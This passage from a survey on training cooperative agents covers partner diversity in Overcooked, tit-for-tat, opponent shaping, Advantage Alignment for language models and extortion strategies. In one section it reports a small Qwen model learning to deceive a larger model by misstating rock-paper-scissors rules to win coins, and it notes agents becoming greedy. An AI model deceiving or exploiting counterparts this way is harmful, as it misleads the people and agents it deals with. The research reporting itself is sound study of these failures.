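*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared regret-based training with training for the worst case in five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game where agents gather apples. Its regret-based method had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in five of the six tasks. A worst-case method scored highest in the remaining kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to make soup alone. But it did worse than every other method in the foraging game and the Forced Coordination kitchen, both of which require agents to work together to score. It had apparently taught agents to work alone,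 which helps only in tasks they can complete without a partner.

An agent may not be able to achieve even low regret with every partner. Wang and colleagues give the example of two agents that must pick up different objects at the same moment. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, so any agent will sometimes fail with at least one of them. The best mixture of caution and trust therefore depends on which partners the agent is likely to meet. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train agents against an adversarially chosen probability distribution over partners. In cooking tasks, these agents were more robust than agents trained through self-play or against a fixed distribution.

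### Finding difficult partners that still cooperate

Minimising regret does not exclude every saboteur. A partner might cooperate only with agents that open with a secret signal, called a handshake, and obstruct all others. The best response to this partner scores well and the agent in training scores nothing, so the agent's regret is high. But the agent cannot learn much from such a partner unless it happens to give the right signal.

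In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues prevented the adversary from inventing handshakes. They first trained a generative model to imitate a population of cooperative Overcooked agents. A list of numbers determines the model's style of play. The adversary can choose these numbers to maximise the agent's regret, but it cannot change the model.

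The researchers also tried replacing the adversary's goal of maximizing regret with that of minimizing the agent's score. The adversary then concentrated on poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner, and the agent it trained did worse. So restricting the adversary to imitations of cooperative agents did not guarantee useful practice.

Forty people each played six rounds, one with each of six agents. In a kitchen where cooks can make either onion or tomato soup, teams with the regret-trained agent scored 38% higher than teams with an agent trained by the best earlier method. In a simpler kitchen, the difference was not statistically significant. The method estimates the best possible score by pairing each partner with a copy of itself. If the copies get in each other's way, the method underestimates the regret and may pass over a partner who would have been useful for training.

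ROTATE creates its partners from scratch and requires them to remain competent. Wang and colleagues use the example of a robot chef to illustrate why competence at the start of a game is not enough. The robot works well in a narrow kitchen but stops permanently for safety if its partner comes too close. A partner who keeps clear can do well with it, but once the robot has stopped, nobody can finish a dish. Lauffer and colleagues' constraint would allow this robot if it were a best response to the partner who keeps clear, because that partner never triggers the stop.

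ROTATE therefore checks what the best possible partner could achieve from situations throughout the game. It trains each new teammate to maximise

2 × regret + λ₁ × V₁ + λ₂ × V₂

Regret is now an average over situations from two kinds of games, those the teammate plays with the agent and those it plays with its own best partner. V₁ and V₂ are the average scores that the best partner could still achieve from the situations in each kind of game. Higher values of λ₁ and λ₂ make the teammate more cooperative. The agent then trains with this teammate and all the earlier ones, so it does not forget how to work with them.

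Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game where either player could choose a "sabotage" action, which took a point from each player and ended the game. When they measured regret only from the start of the game, the generated teammate was almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammate almost never chose it. But training with the most cooperative teammates did not always work best. Intermediate values of λ₁ and λ₂ gave the best results with strangers in the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit, while higher values worked better in the foraging game.

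Wang and colleagues compare the sabotage action to permanent retaliation. Discouraging retaliation makes sense in a game with a shared reward, because punishing a partner hurts the punisher equally. In a social dilemma, it could remove partners an agent needs to meet in training. The conditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma becomes a poor partner for everyone after the first defection, so ROTATE would discourage it. An agent that never trained with anyone who retaliated would have less reason to keep its promises.

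### Partners made from the agent itself

A simpler approach does without a separately trained adversary. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) make partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions:

π_partner = ε π_random + (1 − ε) π_agent

A partner with ε = 0 is a copy of the agent, and one with ε = 1 acts entirely at random. Some of the random policies favour certain actions, such as moving left. The program draws many partners, plays ten games with each, and trains the agent with those whose scores vary most. Scores vary little when the agent always fails or always succeeds, so high variance suggests a partner the agent is still learning to work with.

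The researchers tested agents in five Overcooked kitchens with partners that included random agents, cooks who did only part of the work, and agents trained to be incompatible with others.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 |
| Best response to a varied population | 67.8 |
| Partners with a fixed share of random actions | 76.8 |
| Partners with varying shares and biases, chosen at random | 90.0 |
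| The same partners, chosen by variance | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the wider range of partners, and choosing them by variance added 4.4 points. During training, the selected partners first favoured one direction and later the opposite one. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suspect this happened because partners who broke the agent's current habits made its scores less predictable.

Variance is only a rough guide to what an agent can learn. A partner that tosses a coin to decide whether to work produces very uneven scores, but the agent can do nothing about it. In a study with 12 people, the method still scored higher than self-play and two other methods, and participants found its agents less frustrating. The two other methods swapped ranks when they were tested with people instead of artificial partners, so tests between agents may not predict which method people will work with best.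 The 2026 version of the paper adds a foraging game, where the method also beat the alternatives.

More recent work widens the range of training partners further. *PopGen* (2026) compared training methods by each agent's score with the unfamiliar partner it did worst with. Agents trained with PopGen's partners scored highest on this measure, while self-play agents scored zero in two of the games. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the surroundings, and its agents outperformed those trained with existing methods when paired with unfamiliar partners in the five original Overcooked kitchens.

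### Saboteurs and exploiters

None of this prepares an agent for a partner who only wants to do harm. Such a partner breaks the rationality constraint by definition, so an agent trained under that constraint has not practised with one. In the coin game, every agent scored zero against the sabotage attack, including those that had trained with a manipulator. The attacker collected no coins, so its partner could not score. Worst-case training can help when the agent can work alone, as in Asymmetric Advantages.

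The tests in Overcooked and the coin game also don't measure exploitation for profit, because both players receive the same reward. When the counterclockwise cook reduced the victim's score from 240 to 4.6, it also lost 235.4 points. Although an adversarial search found this cook, it acted as a partner that followed a different convention.

Lauffer and colleagues tested conflicting interests only in small matrix games, including chicken, in which each player can give way or push ahead. The victim's payoff is listed first.

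| | Adversary gives way | Adversary pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Victim pushes ahead** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Pushing ahead is the best response to someone who gives way, so the rationality constraint allows it. The adversary always pushed ahead, and the victim learned always to give way. This guarantees the victim its security value of −1, but it also makes the victim a nearly ideal opponent for a rules-only counterpart. The constraint removes pointless sabotage from training, but training against the worst rational partner can still teach an agent to give way. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the only best response, so the constraint would remove every cooperative partner.

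*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) tested adversarial training in a game that rewards exploitation. Six agents share a resource for 100 rounds, with one unit available per round. Each agent can claim the unit or yield. A single claimant gets all of it, while several claimants waste a fraction *c* and split the rest. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to whichever agent has received the least.

If teammates always yield, they share everything fairly, but a free-rider can take it all. If one other agent claims the same unit as the free-rider, each gets (1 − *c*)/2. With *c* = 0.5, the free-rider gets 0.25 instead of 1, and the agent that contests the unit gets 0.25 instead of 0. A false alarm, in which an agent contests a unit when there is no free-rider, wastes half of it.

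To teach agents the difference, Savcı trained them in games with zero, one or two free-riders and let them see how often each player had claimed. The free-riders also learned, and each new one joined a pool of earlier ones. The table covers values of *c* from 0.3 to 0.9. The last column shows how much a newly trained free-rider took, as a multiple of its fair share.

| Team | Resource delivered without free-riders | Free-rider's share |
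|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 100% | 6 |
| Always claims | 10 to 70% | 1 |
| Trained against learning free-riders | 98% | 1.2 to 1.5 |

This is the clearest evidence here that an agent can learn to resist exploitation without treating good partners as exploiters. Training was less effective when the agents practiced with a free-rider that always claimed, and newly trained free-riders then took 1.9 to 2.2 times their fair share. The agents' own goal also mattered, since adversarial training failed to fix three existing methods for training fair teams. Savcı had rewarded the agents for a high average payoff and small differences among the cooperators.

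The table overstates the protection because, as in the coin game, the attack was weak. The newly trained free-riders avoided retaliation by claiming almost nothing until the last quarter of the game, much like the customer who withheld only the final payment. A free-rider that always claimed and ignored retaliation took 1.3 times its fair share at *c* = 0.3 but 3.9 times at *c* = 0.9, where contesting a unit recovers very little. A lone free-rider was also harder to detect in a larger group, and took 8.8 times its fair share with 24 agents and *c* = 0.9.

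*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) also trains agents with both good and bad counterparts, but keeps them in separate pools. An agent earns its ordinary payoff by playing with a varied pool of cooperative partners. The program deducts one penalty if opponents such as a permanent defector can exploit the agent, and another if the agent is greedy with a second pool of cooperative partners. If the same strategy appears in more than one pool, the agent receives conflicting signals about the same action, and the safety penalties stop working.

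When *c* is 1, contesting a unit destroys it, so an agent gains nothing directly by resisting a free-rider. Savcı found that simple handwritten retaliation rules still held free-riders that learned to their fair share. The trained agents retaliated less reliably, and free-riders took about 1.8 times their fair share against them.

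## Training agents to cooperate conditionally

Researchers wrote by hand the retaliation rules for Savcı's game, the Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy and the Rational Conditional Complier in ContractSim. All of these rules are forms of conditional cooperation, in which an agent cooperates as long as its counterpart does and withdraws or retaliates when it does not. Such a rule is easy to write for a game with a move called "defect", but for a negotiation in ordinary language, someone would have to define in advance what counts as defection and how strongly to respond. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make agents learn conditional cooperation from their own rewards.

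### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the counterpart's last move. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament in which every program played every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit-for-tat scored highest. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entries, whose designers all knew the results of the first. Axelrod thought it did well because it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the counterpart cooperates again, and is easy to understand.

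No rule is best against every set of opponents, and tit-for-tat came only 14th out of 50 in a later tournament closely modeled on Axelrod's. It also does badly when players make mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects), and Alice defects by accident in round 2.

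| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Cooperates, 3 | Defects, 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, 5 | Cooperates, 0 |
| **Bob** | Cooperates, 3 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, 5 |

After one accident, each player punishes the other's last punishment, and they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or start a run of mutual defection. If accidents keep happening at a steady rate, however low, the long-run average falls to 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by coin toss.

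A more generous player lets some defections go. Let *g* be the probability that it cooperates after a defection. A counterpart that defects once gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − *g*, and then gets 0 instead of 3. A single defection therefore doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, which means that *g* can be at most 1/3. A counterpart that defects every time earns 5*g* + (1 − *g*), which is more than 3 only if *g* is above 1/2, so 1/3 is the stricter limit. It agrees with a general formula that Molander published in 1985. (The encyclopedia gives 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it prints gives one third.)

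When two players both forgive one defection in three, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before they cooperate again. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) lists two other remedies. One is contrition, in which a player that defected by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating. This ends the dispute after a single retaliation, but the player has to know that it made the mistake, and a language model that enters the wrong orders in Diplomacy may not realize it has. The other, Pavlov, repeats its last move if the payoff was high and switches if it was low. After an accident, two Pavlov players defect together once and then cooperate again. But against a permanent defector, Pavlov cooperates every other round. It averages 0.5, less than its security value of 1, while the defector averages 3, as much as it would get from honest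 cooperation.

### Taking the other side's learning into account

An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning treats its counterpart as a fixed part of its surroundings. If the counterpart currently cooperates half the time whatever the agent does, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so the agent learns to defect. The counterpart learns the same way, so both end up defecting and earning 1 each. Researchers observed this in small neural networks as early as 1996.

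Opponent shaping, which Lauffer and colleagues used to steer their adversaries, takes the counterpart's learning into account. The first such method was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies and J₁ the first agent's expected reward. LOLA adjusts the first agent by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

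Here Δθ₂ is the counterpart's next learning step, which depends on how the first agent plays. Ordinary learning leaves this term out. Agents trained with it learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) points out.

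*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs much less computation. It assumes that the counterpart is learning to maximise its own reward and chooses an action more often the more reward it expects from it. An agent can then influence the counterpart's choices by changing how much reward each action brings the counterpart.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round *t* with

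A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × (sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ over all earlier rounds *k*) × A²ₜ

- A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage in the current round, and ordinary learning uses only this.
- The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent so far. Because γ is a number slightly below 1, recent rounds count for more.
- A²ₜ is the counterpart's advantage in the current round. It is positive if the round went better than usual for the counterpart.
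- β sets the strength of the whole addition. If β is 0, ordinary learning remains.

In an invented example, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for the counterpart, while defecting has advantages of 1 and −2 respectively. Only the previous round matters, and it went either better than usual for the agent (an advantage of 2) or worse (−2). If it went better, the sum in brackets is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and cooperating scores −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 2.24.

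| | Previous round went well | Previous round went badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate now** | 2.24 | −4.24 |
| **Defect now** | −2.24 | 4.24 |

Ordinary learning would score cooperating at −1 and defecting at 1 in both columns. With the extra term, the agent learns to treat its counterpart as the counterpart has treated it, without being told to copy it. The counterpart then learns that treating this agent well is worthwhile. In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' trained agents played very close to tit-for-tat. The researchers also proved that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions.

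The extra term provably has no effect on agents that are already in equilibrium, so it doesn't disrupt stable cooperation. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the term can't get two agents to stop defecting once they have fully settled into it.

The sum in brackets records how well the agent did but not who was responsible. The agent can therefore mistake bad luck for bad treatment, and with more than two players it may also blame the wrong one. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which multiplies the advantage of every other agent by the same record of the agent's own past and adds up the results. Taken literally, this gives an agent harmed by one free-rider a reason to harm everybody, whereas a Sanctioning Agent in Diplomacy acted against only the player that had broken a contract.

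### Language models learn to be greedy

Language models start out more cooperative than untrained networks. Piche and colleagues tested whether this keeps them from learning to defect. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with each model playing against itself in three ten-round games.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, players divided hats, books and balls without talking, and each player could see how much the items were worth to the other.

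The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins. Each secretly receives a different hand (rock, paper or scissors), and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Afterwards the players see each other's hands and claims, so each can tell before the next round whether the other lied.

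The best joint plan is to be honest and let the player with the winning hand take all ten coins. Over many rounds, the rules give these average payoffs:

| | Other shares | Other claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Claim everything** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Claiming everything guarantees an agent at least 27.5, its security value. This choice always earns the agent 2.5 more than sharing does and lowers the other player's payoff by 25.

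This small gain was enough to make every model greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started with payoffs above the one for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better before turning greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models became greedy without ever doing well. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents kept the convention of telling each other truthfully which hand they held, but they then claimed all the coins instead of sharing them, so the honesty was no longer useful.

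### A small model exploits a larger one

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The larger model was kept fixed between games and reasoned little before each answer. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to win at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept growing.

One of its tricks was to misstate the rules of rock, paper, scissors. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B agreed. In the exploited games, GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not whether the other player might be lying. It could have rejected the claim about scissors without judging the other player's honesty, because it is common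 knowledge that rock beats scissors.

The same training worked against GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though the researchers had the budget for only one run. Both targets are older models with limited time to reason, and newer ones may be harder to fool. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, stopped complying as soon as its counterpart broke a contract in ContractSim. But that counterpart broke the contract openly and could not talk, while the small Qwen model had thousands of games to learn which statements worked on its target.

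### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They ran several games with the same random deal and compared each result with the average of the others, so that agents weren't rewarded for a lucky deal. The agents played about half of their games against earlier versions of themselves. Training requires access to both players' rewards, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would.

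For comparison, they trained cooperators by rewarding each agent for the two players' total payoff, and trained defectors with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen agents from eight training runs.

| Agent | Counterpart | Agent's payoff | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
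| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperators had learned to maximise the total but not to protect themselves. They got less than the 25 that honest sharing should earn against a defector, so they apparently asked for too few coins even when they held the winning hand. The Advantage Alignment agents got only 1.3 less than their security value. More importantly, a defector got 30.0 against them, while they got 41.6 with each other. Against the cooperators, a defector got slightly more than another cooperator would have.

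An agent that adapts to this population should therefore learn to cooperate. Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent to earn as much as possible against them. The new agent found no way to exploit them and learned to share. A best response would still claim everything in the tenth round, because of the last-step problem, but this would add only about 0.25 to its average payoff per round.

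In one sample game, Alice retaliated in round 7 after Bob made a greedy claim, then returned to sharing in round 9 after Bob had shared again. Asking an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not reliable cooperation in the other two games.

Removing parts of the method one at a time gave the following average payoffs when the agents played each other, from three runs each.

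| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of games with the same deal | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term mattered in all three games. Using earlier versions of the agent made a large difference only in Split No-Comm. Comparing games with the same deal did so only in Trust-and-Split, where a player's payoff depends heavily on the hand it is dealt.

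### Where the method failed

Two of the eight training runs in each of Trust-and-Split and Split No-Comm produced greedy agents, and the averages above include these runs. If the two failed pairs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5, as defectors do, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

The failed runs may also explain why Piche and colleagues found that their agents partly exploited unconditional cooperators, averaging 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. If the two greedy agents did as well as ordinary defectors, scoring 50.6 to the cooperators' 17.5, the other six would have averaged about 43 and their partners nearly 44, so there would have been no exploitation in the successful runs. In Split No-Comm, where the reported averages were 134 and 102.7, the same calculation leaves a gap of about 131 to 114, so even the successful agents seem to have taken some advantage of partners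 who never retaliated. These are estimates from averages, not results for individual runs.

The method failed when the researchers tried it on another family of models. They trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the prompt and settings they had chosen for Qwen. After roughly 400 steps, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output. The method might still work on Olmo if the settings were tuned for it, but a developer can't apply it unchanged to any model.

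The strength of the added term, β, also has to be chosen carefully, because agents become greedy if it is too small and can learn to do badly on purpose if it is too large. The formula multiplies a bad past by a bad result for the counterpart, and since both are negative numbers, the product is positive. It can therefore reward an agent for continuing a feud.

### Varied partners and adaptation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* varies the agents' training partners and leaves the formula unchanged, unlike Advantage Alignment, which builds the other side's learning into it. The agents are small neural networks that remember the whole game so far and play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In half of their training games they play another learning agent. In the other half they play a simple program that cooperates with randomly chosen probabilities, one for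 the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

An agent is not told which kind of partner it has. Some programs retaliate and others cooperate or defect almost regardless of what happens, so the agent learns to infer its partner's behaviour from the first rounds and then play the best response. This is in-context learning, in which the agent adapts during a game while its network stays the same.

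With this mixture, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told them at the start who their partner was, they fell into mutual defection, just as they did when they trained without the simple programs. Knowing their partner's identity removed the agents' need to watch and adapt, and an agent that does not adapt gives its partner no reason to influence it through cooperation. The buyer who had to choose between trusting and guarding, by contrast, could only have gained from recognising each supplier in advance, because in that calculation the suppliers' behaviour was fixed.

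One step in the explanation for the cooperation is that an agent that always adapts to its partner can be extorted.

### How extortion works

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, extortion means playing so that the counterpart can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's even more. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can do this with a fixed rule that remembers only the previous round. In one of their examples, the extortioner cooperates with these probabilities:

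| What happened in the previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13, or 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the counterpart cooperated | 7/26, or 27% |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the counterpart does, the long-run average payoffs then satisfy

extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (counterpart's payoff − 1)

For every point that the counterpart gains above the payoff for mutual defection, the extortioner gains three. If the counterpart always defects, both get 1. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. Since 1.91 is the most it can get, a counterpart that seeks only to maximize its own payoff and takes the extortioner's rule as given will learn to cooperate every time. In simulations with a factor of 5 instead of 3, every counterpart that improved its play in small steps ended up always cooperating.

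Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, but its factor is 1, so both sides gain equally. A larger factor increases the extortioner's payoff only up to a point. As the factor grows, the counterpart's best payoff falls towards 1, leaving it little reason to cooperate.

Extortion breaks no promise, but it exploits an adapting agent that treats its counterpart's behaviour as fixed rather than as a demand it could refuse. The agent does better than its security value and may not detect a problem. Press and Dyson say that a player that understands the situation faces a kind of ultimatum. The player can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both sides, in the hope of better terms, but refusing is useless if the extortioner has set its rule and, as they put it, "gone to lunch". *Outlearning extortioners* considers the opposite case, in which the extortioner is also learning, and proposes "unbending" strategies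 that hold out for a fair share.

People also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

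### From mutual extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* tests in stages whether extortion was a step towards cooperation. The researchers first trained an agent only with the simple programs until it adapted well to each of them. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. Finally, they trained two agents that had learned extortion against each other. Within a game, each pushed the other to cooperate more. Further training reinforced this, and both became more cooperative.

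This would not happen between two players using fixed rules like the one in the table. If each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, the only payoffs that satisfy both are 1 and 1. The trained agents avoid this because each adapts while it makes demands, so each can be pushed into cooperating and neither can keep an unfair share. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports that selection likewise favoured generous strategies over extortionate ones in whole populations where successful strategies spread.

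The researchers tried two learning algorithms, and the process was less stable with the more standard one. Some pairs of extortioners that had begun to cooperate later returned to mutual defection. All the experiments used small networks and the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers expect the approach to suit large language models, which already adapt to what they read and have learned from varied text.

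Piche and colleagues' results suggest that such a background is not enough by itself, since their language models had all of it and still became greedy when they trained only with copies of themselves. Adding earlier versions of the agent as partners, without the Advantage Alignment term, did not help either. Those versions were probably too similar to the current agent for it to learn to adapt, but neither group tested this by training a language model with a truly varied pool of partners.

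### Agents that keep a balance of favours

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, give agents a direct incentive to return favours and harm. Their agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much each of the partner's actions changes their own expected reward, compared with what the partner usually does. They also estimate their own influence on the partner in the same way. From these they keep a running balance:

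new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the partner

In each round, the agent receives an extra reward on top of its ordinary one:

extra reward = old balance × agent's influence on the partner

Suppose the partner has just raised the agent's expected reward by 2, so the balance is 2. If the agent then raises the partner's expected reward by 1.5, it gets an extra reward of 3, and the balance falls to 0.5 if the partner does nothing unusual in that round. Harm works the same way. With a balance of −2, lowering the partner's expected reward by 1.5 also brings the agent an extra reward of 3, and the balance rises to −0.5. Because retaliating moves the balance toward zero, the agent retaliates for a limited time, whereas tit-for-tat has no such limit after a mistake.

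Like Advantage Alignment, this reward multiplies a record of the past by the present action's effect on the partner. But the Reciprocator's record contains only what this partner caused, so the agent is less likely to punish the partner for bad luck or another agent's greed. The Reciprocator does not need to know how the partner learns, but it must see the partner's rewards during training.

Against an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator did not sustain cooperation. It first taught its partner to cooperate, but once the partner did so every time, cooperation became its usual behaviour and no longer counted as a favour. The Reciprocator's ordinary reward then took over, and it began to defect. This harmed the partner, which started to defect as well, and the changed balance pushed the Reciprocator back to cooperation. The two repeated this cycle. Zhou and colleagues also set the weight of the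 extra reward by hand and tested the method only in the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game.

### Is exploiting an unguarded partner a success?

A conditional cooperator needs to cooperate with agents like itself and resist defectors, but these requirements do not determine how it should treat a partner that would never retaliate. If an agent's only aim is its own payoff, its best response to an unconditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect every time, and an agent that learns to identify partners and play the best response will tend to do so. An agent playing tit-for-tat never exploits an unconditional cooperator, because it defects only after its partner does and so never discovers that it could defect without retaliation.

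Exploiting unconditional cooperators may make a population safer from defectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which strategies spread or died out according to their payoffs. Tit-for-tat drove out defectors, but it also allowed unconditional cooperators to multiply, and these could then support a new wave of defectors. Pavlov prevents this because, if it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting. In one series of simulations, 90% of runs reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to Pavlov dominated more than 90% of those.

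This argument depends on exploited players dying out or changing their behavior. A frozen language model that loses a thousand negotiations is just as easy to exploit in the next one, and its users bear the losses until its developer notices and retrains it. In Anthropic's market, the people whose agents made worse deals did not notice. The harm to the exploited player can also be far larger than the exploiter's gain. In Trust-and-Split, an agent that claims everything from a partner who shares gains 2.5, while the partner loses 25.

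Zhou and colleagues call the exploitation of simpler learners "fundamentally undesirable" and show that agents can avoid it. They had several agents play the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, with payoffs of about −1 for mutual cooperation and about −2 for mutual defection. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), an earlier method, an agent practises influencing a learner over many complete training runs.

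| Agent | Agent's payoff | Ordinary learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

MFOS earns the highest payoff here, but it leaves the ordinary learner hardly better off than mutual defection would. The Reciprocator earns 0.38 less than MFOS, but its partner earns 0.82 more than MFOS's partner, and the two share the benefits of cooperation almost equally. The Reciprocator also resisted exploitation by MFOS, which gained only a small advantage over it (−0.98 to −1.06). A test that reports only an agent's own payoff would rank MFOS first without showing how little its partner gained.

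## Telling a different convention from exploitation during play

An agent that cooperates conditionally has to decide what counts as a defection. Suppose a buyer orders 100 boxes and receives 50. The supplier may come from a trade where the second half of an order always follows a week later. It may have miscounted, or it may be testing whether the buyer will pay for boxes that never arrive. A buyer who knew the reason would wait in the first case, point out the mistake in the second, and withhold payment in the third. When the buyer doesn't know, withholding payment could drive away an honest supplier, and waiting would give an exploiter more time.

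### Updating a belief

An agent can treat the question as one of probability. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a counterpart is cooperative after the agent has seen it do something:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the act from a cooperator / probability of the act from an exploiter)

For the buyer who chose between relying and guarding, relying is better only when the probability of good faith is above 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1. Suppose that probability starts at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The supplier then asks for payment into a new bank account, which 5% of honest suppliers and 20% of exploiters do. Exploiters are four times as likely to ask for this, so the odds fall to 2.25 to 1. Later the supplier invites the buyer to inspect the goods before paying, which 80% of honest suppliers and 20% of exploiters do, and the odds return to 9 to 1.

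| | Probability that the supplier is honest | Average from relying | Average from guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0.90 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| **After the request** | 0.69 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| **After the invitation** | 0.90 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

The buyer should therefore rely, then guard, then rely again.

Of 1,000 suppliers, 900 are honest and 100 are exploiters. Forty-five of the honest suppliers and 20 of the exploiters ask for a new account, so 69% of the buyer's alarms are false. Guarding against all 65 is still worthwhile, because the buyer gives up 4 with each of the 45 honest suppliers, or 180 in total, and saves 20 with each of the 20 exploiters, or 400.

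When the calculation includes only two kinds of supplier, anyone with unusual habits becomes a suspect. Checking who benefits from the unusual acts helps. A supplier that miscounts at random sends too many boxes about as often as too few, while an exploiter sends only too few. If four deliveries are wrong and all four are short, an exploiter would be 16 times as likely as a random miscounter to produce that pattern. A stranger with a different convention usually loses from the mismatch too, as the counterclockwise cook did in Overcooked. But some honest mistakes also go only one way. A caterer that runs out of ingredients, as Gemini 3.6 Flash often did in ContractSim, always delivers too little.

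### Teammates that may be corrupted

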